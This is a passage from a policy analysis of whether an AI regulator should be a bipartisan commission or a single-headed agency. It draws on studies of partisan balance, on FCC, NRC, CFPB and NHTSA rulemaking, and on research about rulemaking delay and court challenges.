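Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance with Bite*, tested the complaint on appointees to 23 agencies under six Presidents, between 1979 and 2014. The law required partisan balance at every agency except the National Labor Relations Board, which followed such a requirement by custom.

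The study measured ideology with scores that the political scientist Adam Bonica calculated from campaign donations. People who give to similar candidates get similar scores, on a scale from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative). The average donor scores 0, and the standard deviation is 1. Scores were found for 578 of 722 appointees (80%).

| President | Average score, appointees from own party | Average score, appointees from other party | Gap |
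|---|---|---|---|
| Carter (1979–80 only) | −0.494 | 0.301 | 0.795 |
| Reagan | 0.797 | −0.005 | 0.802 |
| George H. W. Bush | 0.846 | −0.162 | 1.008 |
| Clinton | −0.875 | 0.747 | 1.622 |
| George W. Bush | 0.873 | −0.830 | 1.703 |
| Obama (2009–14 only) | −1.015 | 0.902 | 1.917 |

The old complaint was roughly right when the committee heard it but wrong a generation later. The Democrats whom Reagan appointed were, on average, almost exactly in the middle of the scale. By Obama's time, the gap between the two groups was nearly two standard deviations, about 2.4 times as wide as under Carter, though the Carter figure is imprecise because it comes from only 20 people.

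Feinstein and Hemel attribute the change to "partisan sort". In the 1970s there were many liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats. As liberals gathered in one party and conservatives in the other, Presidents could find fewer qualified people in the opposing party who shared their views.

Pressure from opposition senators, who can refuse to confirm a member of their party in name only, does not appear to be the main cause of the ideological distance between these appointees and the President. If it were, the distance should be greatest when the opposition is strongest in the Senate. In a statistical model that allowed for the passage of time and for differences between Presidents, the distance was slightly smaller when the opposition was stronger. In November 2013 the Senate also changed its rules so that a minority could no longer block most nominees. If pressure were the main cause,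 Obama's Republican appointees should then have been more liberal, but over the following year they were a little more conservative than before.

Senators have some influence. Their party leaders often suggest names, as the Republican leader Bob Dole did throughout President Clinton's first term. But the pool of candidates seems to matter more.

The most persuasive evidence that the legal requirement has an effect comes from comparing the balanced commissions with senior posts that have no such requirement. Under Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama, appointees to those posts still clustered around the President's views, while appointees to the commissions increasingly formed two separate groups. Polarisation alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern.

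Donations are an imperfect measure, because an ambitious lawyer might give money to look like a loyal party member. However, a third of the FCC appointees in the data had given to both parties, which is hard to explain as a show of party loyalty. FCC commissioners' scores also changed little after their appointment. A more serious problem with applying the study today is that it ends in 2014. A balance requirement brings in real opponents only if the President fills the other party's seats and does not remove the people in them, and in 2025 President Trump fired Democratic members of several commissions.

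### What disagreement buys

Feinstein and Hemel caution that their results don't show that divided commissions make better decisions. There are two main reasons to think such commissions might.

One benefit of minority commissioners is that they can see what the agency is doing and publish dissents, which alert Congress and show people suing the agency where its weak points are. This could be very useful at an AI regulator, where most test results on new models would be confidential and outsiders couldn't know whether the chair was ignoring a bad one. A minority commissioner could say so publicly, while a worried employee at an agency run by a single administrator might have to leak it. This depends on the chair sharing the results, but a statute could guarantee every commissioner access to them.

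The other reason is moderation. In experiments, like-minded people tend to adopt more extreme views after talking to each other. Feinstein and Hemel cite research by Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein, which found that judges voted much less politically on panels with appointees of both parties. Commissioners might respond in the same way, but they face stronger party pressure than judges do. Feinstein and Zaring describe growing partisan hostility at the FCC, the SEC and three other commissions. Partisan sort has moved the two sides further apart, which probably makes dissents more informative and persuasion less likely.

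However large these benefits are, they have little downside in a commission with a majority. The minority can object and sometimes delay a decision, but it can't block one the way three FEC commissioners can.

### Net neutrality

The drawback is that the next majority can undo what the last one did. Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking particular websites, slowing them down, or charging the sites for faster delivery. The FCC reversed its position on these rules twice in nine years, each time by a party-line vote.

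| Date | FCC decision | Vote | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Adopts the rules | 3–2, Democratic majority | Upheld them in 2016 |
| December 2017 | Repeals them | 3–2, Republican majority | Largely upheld the repeal in 2019 |
| April 2024 | Readopts them | 3–2, Democratic majority | Suspended them in August 2024 and struck them down in January 2025 |

The 2015 rules were in force for three years, and the 2024 rules never took effect. An evenly split commission would almost certainly not have adopted either set of rules, so internet providers would have avoided the reversals. For people who wanted the rules, three years of protection was better than none. But a company that expects a repeal has good reason to delay spending on compliance, which would be a serious weakness in rules requiring AI developers to build expensive security.

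The reversals were possible because the statute was unclear. The FCC's power to impose the rules depended on whether internet access counted as a "telecommunications service" or an "information service". For decades courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so each majority could choose the reading it preferred. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Six months later a federal appeals court decided for itself that internet access was an information service, so the rules were unlawful. A new FCC majority can't reverse that decision on its own.

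The long 2–2 period may have deprived the rules of their best chance of survival. The Democrats waited 32 months for a majority, then completed the rulemaking in only seven. If the vacant seat had been filled from the start, the rules could have reached the courts well before *Loper Bright*. Courts might still have struck them down, since judges were already becoming less willing to let agencies settle major questions under old statutes.

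An AI commission would face the same danger if Congress gave it vague powers. A statute that clearly authorised it to require testing would protect a testing rule from this kind of legal challenge. A later majority could still use the same power to weaken the tests, unless Congress also set minimum requirements.

### New rules for new reactors

Commissions can adapt to new technology, given time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has five members, and no more than three may belong to the same party. It wrote its licensing rules mainly for large reactors cooled by ordinary water, so the rules fitted poorly with newer designs that use other materials, such as molten salt or gas. In January 2019 Congress told the NRC to produce a framework for any type of reactor by the end of 2027.

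The resulting rule is known as Part 53. Staff sent the commissioners a draft in March 2023, and the commissioners took a year to approve a revised version. The NRC published the proposal on 31 October 2024. It approved the final rule on 25 March 2026, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), and the rule took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The process took just over seven years, though the NRC finished about 20 months before its deadline. Marshall and Camacho (2026), in *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors*, call Part 53 the first new rule on reactor licensing in more than three decades.

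Part 53 relies less on prescribing particular equipment than the older rules do. Applicants instead show that their design meets safety requirements, partly by calculating the likelihood and consequences of accidents. This should help the rule last, because a new type of reactor won't necessarily need new rules. Companies can still apply under the older rules. Commissioner Ho Nieh defended the change in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, saying that the NRC wrote the older rules when it knew less about the technology and lacked today's tools for judging safety.

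It is hard to tell how much the commission's structure helped. Congress ordered the work and set the deadline, and during the last stage the NRC was also under pressure from a May 2025 executive order to revise its regulations wholesale. Deciding as a group added the year the commissioners spent with the draft, but that was only about a seventh of the total time. Most of the rest went on drafting, consultation and revision, which a single administrator would also have had to do.

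Seven years is tolerable for reactors, which take years to build and run for decades, but it would be far too long for frontier AI. At METR's latest doubling rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about 25-fold in just the 17 months between the NRC's proposal and its final rule. An AI commission could also write a rule based on results, but it would have to do so much faster.

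## Are agencies run by one administrator faster, and do their rules last?

An agency with one head can act as soon as that person decides. The head also hires the senior staff and sets the agenda, so nobody inside the agency can outvote the head or keep an item from coming up. Supporters call this energy, and they say a single head also makes failure easier to punish, because when a commission does nothing about a danger, each member can blame the others. Alexander Hamilton argued for a single President on the same grounds in 1788, writing that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". But a visible head doesn't guarantee tough oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration has one and still relied heavily on Boeing to check its own aircraft.

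Having a single administrator saves only the time that commission members would have spent reaching a decision. At the NRC, that was about one of the seven years that the Part 53 rule took. Many agencies run by one administrator are also part of a department, so their rules may need the secretary's approval as well as White House review.

The main risk of having a single administrator is that a new one can reverse the agency's policies. Supporters of commissions argue that several members deliberate better than one person and that staggered terms provide continuity.

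### Rules or guidance?

An agency head can save far more time by avoiding the full rulemaking procedure. Romano's *Does Agency Structure Affect Agency Decisionmaking?* (2019) examined whether the CFPB did this more than three commissions that also protect consumers or investors (the SEC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC)). The bureau then had a single director, who was protected from at-will removal, and its budget was outside Congress's annual control.

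Romano collected the four agencies' rules and guidance from April 2011, when the CFPB first took regulatory action, to May 2016. To compare the bureau with other agencies when they were new, she added about five years of CFTC and CPSC activity from the 1970s. This gave 1,116 actions. She then removed technical corrections, internal housekeeping and guidance that only summarised existing rules, which left 684. Of these, 295 were notice-and-comment rules, 185 were rules and orders issued without that process, and 204 were guidance.

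| Agency | Years | Share of actions that were notice-and-comment rules |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB | 2011–16 | 29% |
| SEC | 2011–16 | 58% |
| CPSC | 2011–16 | 58% |
| CFTC | 2011–16 | 50% |
| CPSC when new | 1973–78 | 48% |
| CFTC when new | 1975–80 | 43% |

The CFPB's share appears as 25% elsewhere in the article, but it is the lowest with either figure. The differences among the three commissions were small enough that they could be due to chance.

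Romano also used logistic regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to adjust for the year and whether an action carried out the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the CFPB. Among the three financial regulators, the odds that an action was a notice-and-comment rule were 0.28 times as high at the CFPB as at the other two. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If an SEC action had a 50% chance of being a notice-and-comment rule (odds of 1), a similar CFPB action would have a 22% chance (odds of 0.28). Romano describes the odds as 28% lower, but a ratio of 0.28 means they are about 72% lower.

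Two other explanations, generous funding and deadline pressure, found little support. The result held after controlling for budget per employee, which was included because a well-funded agency might need less outside information. The bureau also had fewer deadlines to meet. Dodd-Frank set 16 rulemaking deadlines for the CFPB, 41 for the CFTC and 69 for the SEC, and rules with deadlines were more likely to go through notice and comment.

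Inherited rules may explain part of the gap. Of the bureau's 25 interim final rules, which take effect before the agency considers comments, 15 carried over rules from the agencies whose work it took over. But the CPSC also inherited rules when it was new, and it still used notice and comment more.

The study doesn't show that having one head caused the difference. The CFPB also differed from the commissions in its funding, and Romano acknowledges that she cannot separate the two effects with her data. Protection from removal is a less likely cause, because CPSC members had it by statute and courts widely assumed that SEC members had it too. The sample includes only one single-headed agency, so the cause could also be something specific to the CFPB, such as the preferences of Richard Cordray, its director for most of the period. A better test would include single-headed agencies that depend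 on annual appropriations and commissions that fund themselves.

Whatever the cause, Romano argues that the bureau's habits made its policies easier to undo. A new director can withdraw guidance almost immediately, whereas repealing a rule requires a second rulemaking. Democrats in Congress had defended the single director as a source of "speed and decisiveness". Romano thinks they wanted policies that would outlast a change of government but got policies that were easier to reverse.

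### Mortgages and payday loans

The bureau's two best-known rules did go through notice and comment. Dodd-Frank required it to write a set of mortgage rules by 21 January 2013, including one making lenders check that borrowers could repay. President Obama appointed Cordray director in January 2012, while the Senate was away. The bureau issued the repayment rule on 10 January 2013, 11 days early, and it took effect a year later.

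Having a single director may not explain why the CFPB met its deadline while the SEC and the CFTC missed many of theirs under Dodd-Frank. The two commissions had more deadlines to meet, and the CFPB had a head start because the Federal Reserve had already published a proposal in 2011. Congress had also provided that the statute's own mortgage requirements would take effect if the bureau missed the deadline, so lenders had reason to want a rule that explained how to comply, and the director had reason to finish one.

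The mortgage rule has also lasted fairly well. In 2020 the bureau rewrote an important part of it, the definition of the loans that give lenders the most legal protection. But the basic duty to check borrowers' ability to repay is in the statute, so no director can repeal it.

Congress hadn't told the bureau to write its rule on payday loans, which are small loans usually due on the borrower's next payday, but had given it general powers over unfair and abusive lending. Cordray proposed the rule in June 2016, issued it in October 2017 and left the next month. The rule again mainly required lenders to check whether borrowers could repay.

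In January 2018 Mick Mulvaney, President Trump's acting director, announced that the bureau would reconsider the rule. Mulvaney's successor, Kathy Kraninger, proposed repealing the repayment requirement in February 2019, postponed its compliance date, and completed the repeal in July 2020, before the requirement had taken effect.

While Cordray was still in office, an American Banker opinion article, *Why a Commission for CFPB May Be in Agency's Best Interest*, warned that the bureau and the market could be "whipsawed by different administrations". It cited the law professor Adam Levitin, who expected a new director to struggle to undo earlier rules. But the article argued that a director could probably find evidence to justify a change, since most regulation involves trade-offs.

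The payday rule is some evidence for each side. A new director repealed its main requirement, but that took 17 months from proposal to final rule, about as long as the original rulemaking, and 30 months from Mulvaney's announcement. The FCC's Republicans, by contrast, repealed net neutrality within 11 months of Trump's first inauguration. So having five members doesn't necessarily slow a reversal, at least once the new President's party has a majority.

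Another part of the payday rule, which limits lenders' repeated attempts to withdraw money from borrowers' bank accounts, survived the repeal. Lenders challenged it in court, and in 2024 the Supreme Court rejected their argument that the bureau's funding was unconstitutional. Lenders had to comply from 30 March 2025. Two days earlier, the bureau announced that it would not prioritise enforcing the limits, which it could do without a comment period or a repeal.

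### An attempt to shrink the bureau

In February 2025 Trump made Russell Vought, the White House budget director, acting head of the CFPB as well. In his first months Vought tried to dismiss 90% of the staff and refused to request new funding, according to *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s curious resurgence* (Reiter, 2026). Congress had protected the bureau's budget from hostile legislators by funding it through the Federal Reserve, but the director has to request the money, so a director hostile to the bureau can withhold funding by not asking for it.

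*Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a 1 December 2026 report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations of companies and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It had started one new case since adopting its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year previously. The bureau told GAO that it wanted to reduce the burden on companies and respect the limits of its authority.

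A judge blocked mass dismissals at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in March 2025, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that order in June 2026 (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). In July, the bureau and its union agreed to pause layoffs until the Senate confirmed a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). The bureau still lost 679 people, almost 40% of its staff, through retirements and voluntary departures between January 2025 and July 2026. Its latest plan would cut the workforce by 67%.

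By mid-2026 the bureau was also becoming active again, with different aims. Reiter describes closer supervision of small financial institutions that serve low-income communities and a rule that made it harder for immigrants to get loans. A bureau spokesperson said that Vought was bringing the agency back within the law after abuses by earlier administrations. Within 18 months, one official had tried to dismantle the agency and begun using it for new policies.

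The size of the bureau may now depend largely on what one new director decides. Vought's time as acting director ended on 1 August, and Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, took over (Berry, 2026, *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*). Trump's nominee for permanent director is Brian Johnson, who worked at the bureau during Trump's first term. Johnson told senators that he had an "open mind" about staffing (Law360, *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*). A Senate committee approved him on a party-line vote in September (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*). His nomination was still before the full Senate on 7 December, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged senators in a letter to confirm him (*Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director*, 2026).

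A commission probably wouldn't have prevented this by itself, because Trump dismissed Democratic members of several commissions in the same year. But a minority member who kept their seat could have told the public what was happening. GAO reports that the bureau didn't answer its questions about trends in supervision, leaving Congress with limited information.

Since the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling, the President has been able to fire the CFPB's director at any time, which gives the director more reason to follow the President's wishes. The agency's record in 2025 and 2026 is therefore better evidence about a single head under presidential control than about the independent director Congress originally designed.

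### Driverless cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is run by one administrator and regulates driverless cars, one of the most visible uses of AI. It is part of the Department of Transportation, depends on annual appropriations, and has never had the CFPB's insulation from politics.

NHTSA can move quickly when it already has the legal power it needs. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, without first asking for public comment. It could loosen the order just as easily, and from June 2025 it gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. In October 2025 the agency opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo taxi drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and Waymo recalled the software in December. Such a recall deals with a specific defect in one company's product, much as an order to suspend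 an AI model would.

The agency sometimes relies on persuasion too. In July 2026 the department urged developers to keep their vehicles from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. It told them to find fixes but didn't issue a rule requiring any.

General standards for driverless cars have taken much longer. In late 2020, NHTSA first asked the public how it should design a safety framework for automated driving. Nearly six years later, in July 2026, the administration was still developing requirements for how the cars should behave on the road, according to *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026). NHTSA was also still working out how to measure whether a driverless car drives safely. The Office of Management and Budget's list of planned federal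 rules includes a NHTSA project to ask for comments on how to assess automated driving, and the agency hopes eventually to identify skills that it can check with objective, repeatable tests.

A commission would have had the same difficulty. Driving safely involves countless situations, and an agency may learn little about the rest from a test that covers only a few. The problem is harder for frontier AI because the models have many more uses.

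It is easier to remove a requirement that no longer makes sense. In June 2026, the Department of Transportation proposed letting vehicles built only for automated driving omit the brake pedal, which would help Tesla and Amazon's Zoox (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*).

NHTSA also shows that a single-headed agency can keep working through a vacancy. Between January 2017 and September 2025, it had a Senate-confirmed administrator for only a few months, in 2022. Acting leaders and deputies ran it the rest of the time, and it continued to investigate defects and write rules. The FEC, by contrast, could not make rules when it lost its quorum.

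One of the rules NHTSA finished without a confirmed administrator requires automatic emergency braking in new cars. Congress ordered the rule in November 2021, the agency issued it in April 2024, and manufacturers had until September 2029 to comply. Under new leadership, the agency moved to give them two more years (NHTSA, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The rule survived the change of President, probably partly because Congress had ordered it.

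Fuel economy standards have been less stable. NHTSA weakened them in 2020 under Trump and raised them in 2022 and 2024 under Biden. In September 2026 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, signed *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), which resets the standards for model years 2022 to 2031. Manufacturers had already sold many of the cars it covers. All these changes went through notice and comment, which didn't protect the standards from a President determined to change them.

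### What the nuclear regulator learned in an emergency

Some of the best evidence for having one person in charge during an emergency comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's response to the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. The law gave the commission's five members equal responsibility for its decisions and barred them from delegating their emergency powers to the chair. Staff had to take direction from the whole group. According to the White House's *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), no single politically accountable person could speak for the agency when the President or a governor asked what to do.

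President Carter's commission of inquiry recommended replacing the NRC with a single director. One of its members explained in Time's *Energy* that a group delays decisions while "searching for the lowest common denominator of agreement". In *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980*, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) favored a stronger chair for daily operations but considered a commission better than a single director at deciding nuclear policy.

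Under Carter, the White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980) left policy, rulemaking and the judging of cases with all five commissioners. It gave the chair the power to declare an emergency at a particular facility, decide how to respond and issue orders. The chair must follow the commission's existing policy, keep the other commissioners informed as far as the emergency allows, and give them a full report afterwards. The U.S. Code's *Title 42* now also requires the chair to notify the other commissioners and four congressional committees within a day of starting to use these powers.

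Some commissioners worried that under this arrangement they would lose access to information and be unable to hold the chair to account. The White House declined to say whether the plan would have prevented the accident, calling the question too speculative. But it had good reason to think that five people with equal authority were poorly suited to managing a fast-moving crisis. NHTSA's record on defects also supports having a single head, though its legal powers and experienced staff matter as much.

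The evidence only slightly favours commissions for making rules that last. Romano argues that commissioners bring different views to a rule and that courts are more likely to uphold a unanimous decision because opponents have no dissent to cite. Members with staggered terms may also defend a rule they voted for. These are sensible reasons to expect better rules, but her data cover how agencies made policy, not how long it lasted. The FCC's reversals on net neutrality show that a commission provides little continuity when its members vote by party. The CFPB's mortgage rule lasted better than its payday rule, although both came from an agency with a single director, mainly because Congress had written the mortgage rule's central duty into the statute.

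A government could adapt the NRC's arrangement for AI by letting the chair suspend a model immediately in an emergency while leaving general rules to the full commission. The statute would have to define an emergency carefully. The NRC's chair can act on a particular facility or on nuclear materials that the commission regulates, but thieves who copy an AI model can run it on computers anywhere. An AI commission's chair would therefore need power over the companies that rent out those computers as well as over the model's developer.

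## How much of the delay comes from procedure rather than structure?

The NRC's commissioners deliberated for about one of the seven years that Part 53 took, so their deliberation doesn't account for most of that time. Many legal scholars blame slow rulemaking on procedure, which binds an agency regardless of how many people lead it. They say that lawsuits, White House review and required analysis have "ossified" rulemaking. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), coined the term in 1990, and the law professor Thomas McGarity set out the argument in 1992.

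McGarity dated the slowdown in rulemaking to the 1970s. Before then, an agency could publish a short proposal, read the comments and issue its rule. Federal judges began taking a "hard look" at rules, so agencies had to explain their reasoning at length, consider alternatives and justify any change from earlier policy. President Nixon started a form of White House review, and President Carter required cost-benefit analysis of major rules. McGarity argued that agencies responded by taking longer, abandoning proposals, regulating less, or making policy in ways that avoided these procedures.

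### How long rules take

If this is right, agencies should have issued fewer rules after the mid-1970s, dropped more proposals and taken longer to finish the rest. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked these predictions against the notice-and-comment rules of the Department of the Interior, whose agencies oversee public lands, national parks and endangered species.

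| Interior Department rules | 1950–75 | 1976–90 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Final rules issued within about 200 days of the proposal | 80% | 40% |
| Final rules issued within a year | 90% | 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

Only the prediction about time was correct. The department issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period and completed almost the same share of its proposals. It took longer, but it still finished about 90% of the later rules within two years. Fewer than 1% of all rules took five years or more.

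Agencies used some of the extra time to explain their rules better. In 1959 the Park Service answered public comments on one rule by stating that it had considered "all relevant matters presented". In 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words in reply to comments on a rule about signs and structures in a park opposite the White House.

The same researchers also studied the whole federal government, using its twice-yearly list of planned rules. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* reports that rules took a median of 12 months from proposal to completion and an average of 18. Half the rules important enough for White House review were finished within a year, and three-quarters within 30 months. The Regulatory Review puts the share of rules that took more than three years at about 10%, but the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) cites the same study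 as finding that a quarter took at least 41 months.

Agencies differ a great deal in speed, but the number of people in charge doesn't seem to explain why. The SEC, with five commissioners, took a median of 8 months, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with one head, took 24. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration also has one head and took only 3. These agencies write very different kinds of rules, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of structure, but it doesn't support the idea that a single administrator reliably produces faster rules.

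### What the averages leave out

A rule requiring safety tests for frontier AI would probably count as "economically significant", meaning that it would have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. According to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), a Public Citizen study found that such rules took about two and a half years on average, and almost four at the EPA. The average was over four years when an agency first published an advance notice asking for ideas. Public Citizen counted from when a rule first appeared on the government's list, so its figures include work before the proposal that the Yackees' figures omit.

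The averages leave out rules that agencies never propose. NHTSA's framework for driverless cars, which it first asked the public about in 2020, would not count as slow until the agency proposed and finished it. Yackee and Yackee accept that they can't measure how many rules agencies decided not to attempt. They describe an earlier study by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, which found that NHTSA lost six of twelve court cases over its rules but only one over a recall. The agency then largely stopped writing new rules and relied on recalls instead.

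In *Political Cycles of Rulemaking*, O'Connell (2007) found mixed evidence on whether procedure slows rulemaking, using federal data from 1983 to 2003. Agencies were still completing many notice-and-comment rules, but they were also issuing more rules without asking for comments first, which suggests that they found the normal procedure burdensome. The most likely interpretation is that most rules move fairly quickly and a minority of large, disputed ones are long delayed. AI rules would often be among the delayed ones.

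White House review seems to cause less delay than its critics suppose. Law professor Dan Farber calculated on Legal Planet that formal review took an average of 5.8% of the time spent on economically significant rules, or a little under two months of a 30-month rulemaking. He couldn't count informal talks before an agency submits its draft, or the time staff spend preparing for objections.

An earlier study by the Yackees covered 14,495 rules that agencies began between 1988 and 2006. The law professor Cary Coglianese explains in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* that rules reviewed by the White House tended to finish sooner than others, after accounting for differences such as budgets and deadlines. This may be because agencies give these rules more attention. Review was linked to further delay only among the minority of rules that had already taken more than about 21 months.

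Much heavier procedures appear to slow agencies down. Congress requires the FTC to use a process partly modelled on a trial when it writes general rules against unfair or deceptive business practices. For many rules that Congress specifically orders, the FTC uses ordinary notice and comment. *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking* (Lubbers, 2016) compared how long the two processes took. According to JD Supra, the trial-like process took almost six years on average, and notice and comment took less than one.

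The same five-member commission used both procedures, so its structure can't explain the gap. Part of the gap may come from the subjects of the rules, since the FTC wrote the faster ones with clear instructions from Congress. Even so, a sixfold difference is far larger than any in the evidence comparing commissions with agencies run by a single head.

### Delay as a tactic

Agencies also choose their pace. Potter, a political scientist, analysed more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus and found that rules moved significantly more slowly when the President, Congress or the courts were more likely to disagree with the agency. The complexity of the rules did not explain the pattern. In *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, she calls the delay "slow-rolling". The agency waits in the hope of a friendlier President or Congress. When political conditions are favourable, it hurries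 to finish the rule before they change.

MacDonald and McGrath (2019), in *A Race for the Regs*, also found that agencies finished rules from 1997 to 2014 faster when one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress, and faster still when Congress had set a deadline.

Structure affects delay by changing whom an agency has to worry about. A single head whom the President can dismiss has little reason to stall a rule unless the President dislikes it, in which case the head has strong reason to. Commissioners with protected terms had more freedom to press ahead with rules the President disliked. Giving the President control would therefore speed up AI rules under some Presidents and slow them down under others.

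### Commands and deadlines

Congress can shorten the wait by ordering an agency to write a rule instead of merely allowing it to. Between 1950 and 1987, Congress passed 348 laws giving the Interior Department new rulemaking powers. In 69 of them, it required a rule, using "shall" or "must", and about half of those led to a published proposal within a year. Where Congress wrote "may", fewer than 20% did. After four years, the shares were about 60% for "shall" or "must" and 25% for "may".

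Congress may use "shall" for the subjects it cares about most, and agencies would hurry on those anyway. But the gap remained after accounting for congressional hearings, the law's complexity and the department's workload. A command also gives people something to enforce in court. Conservationists who sued to make federal officials protect river herring lost partly because the statute said only that the officials "may" prepare a plan.

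Deadlines help less than one might expect. The Congressional Research Service cites *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) as finding that rulemaking took 511 days on average, and around 100 days less when Congress set a deadline. That reduction is about a fifth of the total, and METR's measure of AI ability now doubles in roughly the same 100 days. Agencies met 27% of the deadlines in the study. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty, 2019) found that agencies often finish overdue rules before the next major election, which fits Potter's account of political timing.

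A deadline works better when the law specifies what happens if the agency misses it. Lawyers call such a provision a hammer. In 1984 Congress told the EPA to regulate certain ways of disposing of hazardous waste, and provided that those methods would become illegal if it didn't. Under a 1990 law on food labels, the FDA's proposed rules would become final if the agency hadn't finished within 24 months. The FDA substantially met that deadline, although it habitually missed others.

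The FDA moved quickly, but it neglected other duties, left decisions to junior staff and rushed some scientific questions. Congress could still write a default requirement for AI into the statute, such as a basic testing duty that applies until the regulator replaces it with a better one. The CFPB's mortgage rule had a default of this kind. Congress would need to draft the default carefully, because companies might have to follow it for years.

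### Do faster rules lose in court?

Agencies also control how their staff work together. Some have one office draft a rule and then send it to the lawyers and economists for approval, while others have everyone work on it from the start. Carrigan and Mills (2019), in *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, compared these approaches using economically significant rules from 2007 to 2010. They looked up the jobs of the staff each agency listed as contacts for a rule and counted how many kinds of specialist were closely involved.

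Each additional kind of specialist involved was associated with finishing the rule in over 30% fewer days. For an 18-month rulemaking, that would save more than five months. An AI regulator could get this benefit whatever its structure by having its engineers, economists and lawyers draft together.

However, when a rule took one standard deviation less time than average, the chance that a court would strike down at least part of it was more than seven percentage points higher. Carrigan and Mills also found a statistically significant link between the mix of staff and defeat in court, with speed as the intermediate step.

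Haste could plausibly cause these defeats, because judges examine the agency's record, and a rushed agency may overlook an alternative or answer an important objection badly. But the data don't prove that it did. Agencies may hurry the rules that matter most to the President, and opponents are likely to fight those rules hardest. The data could also understate the harm from haste, because difficult rules tend both to take longer and to attract strong legal challenges.

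Even if speed accounts for all seven points, the added risk is acceptable for an urgent rule, especially when a court may strike down only part of it. The risk would not be worth taking for a rule that requires companies to build expensive security, because a defeat would waste much of the money and make them slower to comply next time.

### Old statutes after *Loper Bright*

Even a carefully prepared rule will fail if the statute doesn't authorise it. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, because *Loper Bright* ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which they accepted agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws.

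Courts may still give weight to an agency's opinion, particularly if the agency formed it when the law was new and has held it ever since. An agency applying a decades-old law to AI can rarely claim either. Under the "major questions" doctrine, the agency also needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.

The FCC had a fairly easy case when it treated a cloned voice as an "artificial" one. The FTC would have a much harder time arguing that its power over "unfair" business practices lets it make developers test whether their models can help with cyberattacks. Judges might agree, but companies would have good reason to wait for the ruling before spending much on compliance.

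The FDA's attempt to regulate tobacco shows how long a weak legal basis can delay regulation. In 1996 the agency claimed authority over cigarettes under a 1938 law on drugs and medical devices. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000, and Congress didn't grant the power until 2009.

Congress can't solve the problem with general wording alone. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the Copyright Act of 1976, which Congress tried to make technology-neutral. Home video recorders and digital streaming still led to disputes that lawmakers hadn't foreseen. It is safer for Congress to explicitly delegate decisions to the agency, such as which models count as frontier AI. *Loper Bright* allows this, and judges then check that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned sensibly.

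New companies can also challenge old rules. In *Corner Post* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the usual six-year period for suing over a rule begins when the rule first harms the plaintiff. A developer founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a rule from 2028. Congress can prevent this by requiring that all challenges be filed soon after publication, as it does for many EPA rules.

### Faster legal tools

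Agencies have several ways to act without completing a full rulemaking first.

**Good cause and interim final rules.** Agencies can save months by skipping the comment period, or by taking comments only after an interim final rule is in force, but courts read the good-cause exception narrowly. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites a case in which judges let aviation officials skip comments on rules to keep people they considered security risks from holding pilots' licences. In 2012 the same court struck down an interim EPA rule that let a manufacturer of truck engines pay penalties instead of meeting emissions limits. A court would probably want evidence of a particular danger from AI. Rapid improvement in models is unlikely to be enough, because the same argument could be used to skip comments every month.

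Skipping public comment also deprives regulators of information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that regulators depend on technical expertise that AI companies are often best placed to supply, which increases the risk of capture. Comments let outside researchers contradict the companies. It may be better for agencies to process comments faster than to skip them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using AI to group comments by the issues they raise and record how the agency answered each one. That would help with rules that attract many comments, such as an EPA air-quality standard that drew 700,000.

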